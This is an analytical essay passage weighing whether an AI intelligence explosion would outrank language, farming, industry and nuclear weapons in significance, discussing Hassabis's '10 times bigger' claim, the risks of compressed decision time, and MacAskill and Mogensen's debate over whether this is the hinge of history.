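The fifth premise, which people often assume without argument, is that a faster and larger transition is more significant. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) suggested that, if the leaders of the AI companies are right, people may be entering "the most consequential technological transition in human history", but much of its evidence was about the pace of AI research. People who agree about how fast the world is changing can still disagree about how much it matters, depending on what they count besides speed.

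### Five criteria and five transitions

There are at least five reasons to call a transition significant:

- Speed is how quickly it went from its first steps to wide use.
- Size is how much more people could do at the end than at the start.
- Breadth is how many people and activities it affected.
- Irreversibility is how hard it would be to go back.
- Effect on lives is how much better people's lives became.

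The table ranks five transitions, with 1 as the fastest, largest and so on. The first four rows describe what has happened so far. The last row assumes that AI compresses decades of research into a year or two and that the results then reach the whole economy. The rankings are rough judgements, and several are close.

| | Speed | Size | Breadth | Irreversibility | Effect on lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
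| Language | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Farming | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Industry | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Intelligence explosion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Unknown |

Language ranks last if transitions are judged by speed. Researchers disagree about when it began, but it probably took tens or hundreds of thousands of years to develop. Nuclear weapons took less than seven years, from the discovery of fission in December 1938 to the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

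Farming and industry raised world output by similar multiples. If Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC and Maddison's for 1700 are right, output rose about 230-fold between those dates and about 200-fold from 1700 to 2019. Industry ranks higher because it also made the average person much richer. Language ranks first if a transition gets credit for everything that later depended on it, since people could hardly have taught each other to farm or build steam engines without language. But that rule always favours the earliest event in a chain, so the evolution of lungs would rank above language. If language gets credit only for what people achieved before they began to farm, it drops to near the bottom.

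Language is also the hardest of these changes to undo. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils created a new sign language. Nuclear weapons are easier to give up, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six bombs around 1990. But people can't forget how to build them, and a nuclear war could do permanent damage.

The table's comparison is somewhat unfair because it ranks an intelligence explosion by what could happen and nuclear weapons by what has happened. If it counted the possibility of such a war, nuclear weapons would rank much higher on size, breadth and irreversibility.

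Judged by its effect on people's lives, industrialization has the best record, since life expectancy has risen from under 30 years to about 73. Farming made many people less healthy, but by 1700 it was feeding about 150 times as many people as had lived in 10,000 BC, so anyone who counts each additional worthwhile life as a benefit would rank it near the top. Any ranking of language is a guess, because nobody can compare people's well-being before and after it. An intelligence explosion could rank first if it led to cures for most diseases, or last if people lost control of it.

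How the transitions rank in significance depends on the criterion. An intelligence explosion clearly ranks first only on speed, which is part of its definition.

### Earlier leaps in intelligence

Language is a particularly close rival to AI because it also changed how people think. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, that several "intelligence explosions" have already happened, and that they came from new ways of thinking together rather than from better individual brains. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions outlast and outperform their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the wider economy, but the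 system he worked in could manage that economy better than he could.

Evans and colleagues think AI continues this sequence, because language models learn from the accumulated writing of millions of people. They also cite their own finding that models such as DeepSeek-R1 do better on hard problems when they simulate a debate between several points of view. They conclude that the traditional picture of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong". They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, and they say it is "already here".

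The historical evidence is mixed. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, which probably helped make language possible. People in Mesopotamia were writing more than 5,000 years ago, but most of the world's adults couldn't read until about the middle of the twentieth century. Evans and colleagues also use "explosion" without requiring that the change be fast.

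Their argument is also compatible with automated AI research. If a company runs millions of copies of a program that share results and criticise each other's work, those copies already form a society of the kind they describe, and that society could still improve very quickly. The essay gives good reason to doubt that one machine would do everything alone, but it barely addresses how fast the group could progress.

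### "Ten times bigger" than the Industrial Revolution

The best-known attempt to quantify AI's significance comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI lab Google DeepMind. He told *The Guardian* in 2025 that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*). In a conversation at Stanford (transcript published by McDowell, 2026), he left out the "maybe". He said the change would take a decade instead of a century, multiplied the two factors of ten to get "a hundred X", and said even that was probably an underestimate.

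One transition can be a hundred times as fast as another but change the world only ten times as much. Suppose the Industrial Revolution changed the world by 100 units in 100 years, an average of one unit a year. A transition that changed it by 1,000 units in ten years would average 100 units a year.

It's also unclear what would be ten times bigger. Industrialization and the changes that followed added about 36 years to average life expectancy by 2000, and Hassabis presumably doesn't mean that AI will add 360 years. Income is a more natural measure, but it's still very ambiguous. Suppose the Industrial Revolution doubled income per person in a century, roughly as happened in Britain between 1760 and 1860. Ten times that gain would be a rise of 1,000%, to 11 times the starting level. Reaching that level in ten years would require growth of about 27% a year.

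The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* describes the same remark as ten industrial revolutions in one decade. If each one doubled income, income would have to double every year, and people would end up 1,024 times as rich. The final incomes under the two readings differ by a factor of 93.

Hassabis says only that he "sometimes" quantifies it this way, and in the Stanford conversation he criticised other AI leaders for being "way too certain". His numbers make sense as a vivid way of saying "much bigger and much faster", but they can't serve as a forecast until somebody specifies what they measure.

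### The same change in ten years or two hundred

Two hypothetical worlds start and end alike. In both, average income rises tenfold, doctors learn to cure most diseases and machines take over most work, but the change takes ten years in one world and two hundred in the other. Its size, breadth and irreversibility are the same in both, so any difference in significance must come from speed.

Income in the slow world grows by about 1.2% a year, less than Americans have been used to since the nineteenth century, so many people there might complain of stagnation. Children can learn different trades than their parents did, and hardly anyone has to change occupation halfway through life. In the fast world, income grows by about 26% a year, and someone who trains as an accountant at 25 may find no accounting jobs left at 35.

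But people in the fast world also get the benefits sooner. If the change proceeds steadily in both worlds, the average improvement arrives 95 years earlier in the fast one. Billions of people would live to receive cures that came too late for their counterparts in the slow world.

Speed therefore matters a great deal to those who live through the change, but much less to everyone afterwards. If the changed world lasts a million years, a 95-year delay is less than 0.01% of its history, and a distant historian might reasonably treat the two transitions as equally significant.

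All this assumes that both worlds end up in the same place. A fast transition could easily lead somewhere else, because people would have less time to make the decisions that shape it.

### A century of events in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate this problem by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and first tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later.

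The Cuban missile crisis would have begun in late 1928 and lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to persuade his submarine's captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had only 24 hours to decide.

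If everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, the same events would happen faster and people would make the same decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also imagine technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would then have a tenth of the time to understand the same inventions.

The compressed century is an illustration, and parts of it would be physically impossible, because armies and ships can't move ten times as fast just because research does. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect progress in every subject to speed up equally, and they accept that AI advisers could help people make better decisions. But people would still need time to read the advice, argue about it and vote.

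The point holds even if some things speed up more than others. Manchester did not have its own members of Parliament and an elected council until more than thirty years after 1800. If technology changed ten times as fast but political reform took just as long, a thirty-year delay would span three hundred years of technological change at the old rate. Governments might adapt faster under pressure, as they often do in wartime, but probably not ten times as fast in every area.

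The best case for including speed in the fifth premise is that a faster transition can make a bad outcome more likely, and if that outcome is permanent, speed can affect the whole future. Speed doesn't automatically make a transition more significant. The argument depends mostly on irreversibility, because people can usually correct a hasty decision if its effects are reversible.

### The "hinge of history"

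Several writers judge a period's significance by how much it could affect everything after it. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive period, because people were gaining the power to transform their surroundings and themselves. He added that if humanity survived this period, its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

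Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes a similar case in his "Most Important Century" essays on the blog Cold Takes. He argues that AI could automate science and technology this century and lead to a future unlike anything people know. He relies partly on the long-run growth record, but thinks his conclusions would still look about right if history turned out to be a series of separate growth modes. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, also on Cold Takes, he calls it "very reasonable" to react at first by demanding extremely good arguments for something so wild.

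In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that the claim is probably false. He defines a period's "influentialness" as how much good someone in that period could expect to do with a given amount of money or effort. This measure differs from all five criteria in the table. The origin of language would score very low on it, because nobody at the time could have known how to steer it.

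He chose this definition to help people decide whether to give money now or invest it and give later. At a return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor who cares about the distant future needs a strong reason to give now. Unusually good opportunities in the present would be one such reason. They might exist if people face an unusually high risk of extinction that they can reduce, or if someone is about to build an AI that fixes its own or its makers' values in place forever.

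### How much the prior matters

MacAskill's main objection is that any one period is very unlikely to be the most influential. He argues that, without other information, people should reason as if they were a random sample of everyone who ever lives. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a person's chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, which he compares to being dealt a royal flush three times in a row.

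Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, so we don't doubt an order just because it was improbable. But if the cards come out in perfect sequence, it's much more likely that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill finds the claim that we live at the hinge of history suspicious in the same way. People easily see the importance of their own time, and those who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to exaggerate it. He therefore thinks poor reasoning is a better explanation for the belief than its being true.

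Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence would have to be:

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial with a barely significant result has a factor of about 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive".

In an earlier draft, he suggested there might be a million centuries to come, on average. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is 1 in a million. Decisive evidence would raise that to only about 1 in 10,000, and reaching 10% would take a Bayes factor of about 111,000. The table compares this prior with two others.

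| Reason for the prior | Prior for this century | After a factor of 3 | After a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of a million centuries are equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.01% |
| There is a 10% chance that the top century falls in a fast-growth era of 100 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |
| There is a 10% chance that this century is the last | about 1 in 10 | 25% | 92% |

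The middle row is based on what MacAskill considers the strongest argument on the other side. Rapid growth can't last, because after 10,000 years of even 2% annual growth, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy 10 billion billion times the size of today's. People invent dangerous or powerful technologies more often when technology advances quickly, so the most influential century may well fall within the era of fast growth. If that era lasted only five centuries instead of a hundred, the prior would be 1 in 50, and decisive evidence would raise it to 67%.

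The last row comes from a reply by another philosopher, Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. He points out that the prior is the average of one divided by the number of remaining centuries, not one divided by the average number. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that 1.1 million remain. If this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential of those remaining, so the prior is at least 10%. Dividing one by the average number of centuries, which is about a million, would give a prior of about 1 in a million.

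Mogensen also thinks MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will have a vast future, so anyone who knew it to be true would have no need to worry about extinction. Parfit, however, thought the period was decisive because humanity might not survive it.

The correction is mathematically right, but it doesn't settle the dispute. If this is the last century, it ranks as the most influential by default, even if nobody could have prevented the end. The unit also matters. Mogensen uses a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation, which gives a prior of about 1 in 77,000 for being among the million most influential people still to come. That is vastly higher than one in a million trillion, but still small. If humanity does survive, as Parfit hoped, the 10% case no longer applies and the prior is tiny again. The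 claim that this century decides a very long future then needs other strong evidence, such as the link between influence and fast growth.

Nobody can calculate the Bayes factor for arguments about AI. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments deserve much more weight than one good clinical trial. He wrote that before companies had begun to automate their own research. This automation is better evidence than philosophical argument alone, but it concerns the speed of AI progress more directly than its permanent effects.

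MacAskill also has an argument that doesn't rely on priors. An educated European in 1600 could have done less good with a given sum than people can now, because of mistaken beliefs such as that piles of straw produce mice and that slavery is natural. Knowledge will probably keep improving, so later generations should be more influential. Mogensen replies that someone deciding whether to spend or invest has to compare the good each would do. If a coin did one unit of good in 1600 whether people spent or invested it, and does ten units today either way, influence has risen tenfold but no one has a reason to wait.

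### Whether every generation thinks its own time exceptional

People made such claims long before computers. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser who urged the king of Qin in the third century BC to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". In July 1969 President Nixon called the week of the first moon landing the greatest since the Creation.

These examples don't show that every generation thinks this way, because it's easy to collect striking quotations and leave out everyone who thought otherwise. The Greek poet Hesiod, for example, writing around 700 BC, believed he lived in a miserable age of iron and wished he had been born earlier or later. Li Si was also partly right, because although the Qin dynasty fell within 15 years of unifying China in 221 BC, later rulers kept returning to the model of a single empire for two thousand years.

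The feeling of living at a special time is almost no evidence that the time is special, but it doesn't count against that claim either. If people have the feeling in 90% of ordinary centuries and in every exceptional one, its Bayes factor is only about 1.1. Showing that the present is different requires evidence that people in 221 BC or 1969 didn't have, such as measurements of AI doing AI research.

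Some of these generations may also have been right about the past and wrong about the future, since if change keeps accelerating, each generation can correctly say that it is the fastest so far. MacAskill's million future centuries are a reason to suspect that something more important will eventually happen. They have little bearing on comparisons with earlier centuries, whose growth, inventions and life expectancy people can at least try to measure. Hassabis compares AI only with the past, so he could be right even if people in the year 3000 live through something larger, but Parfit would then have been wrong.
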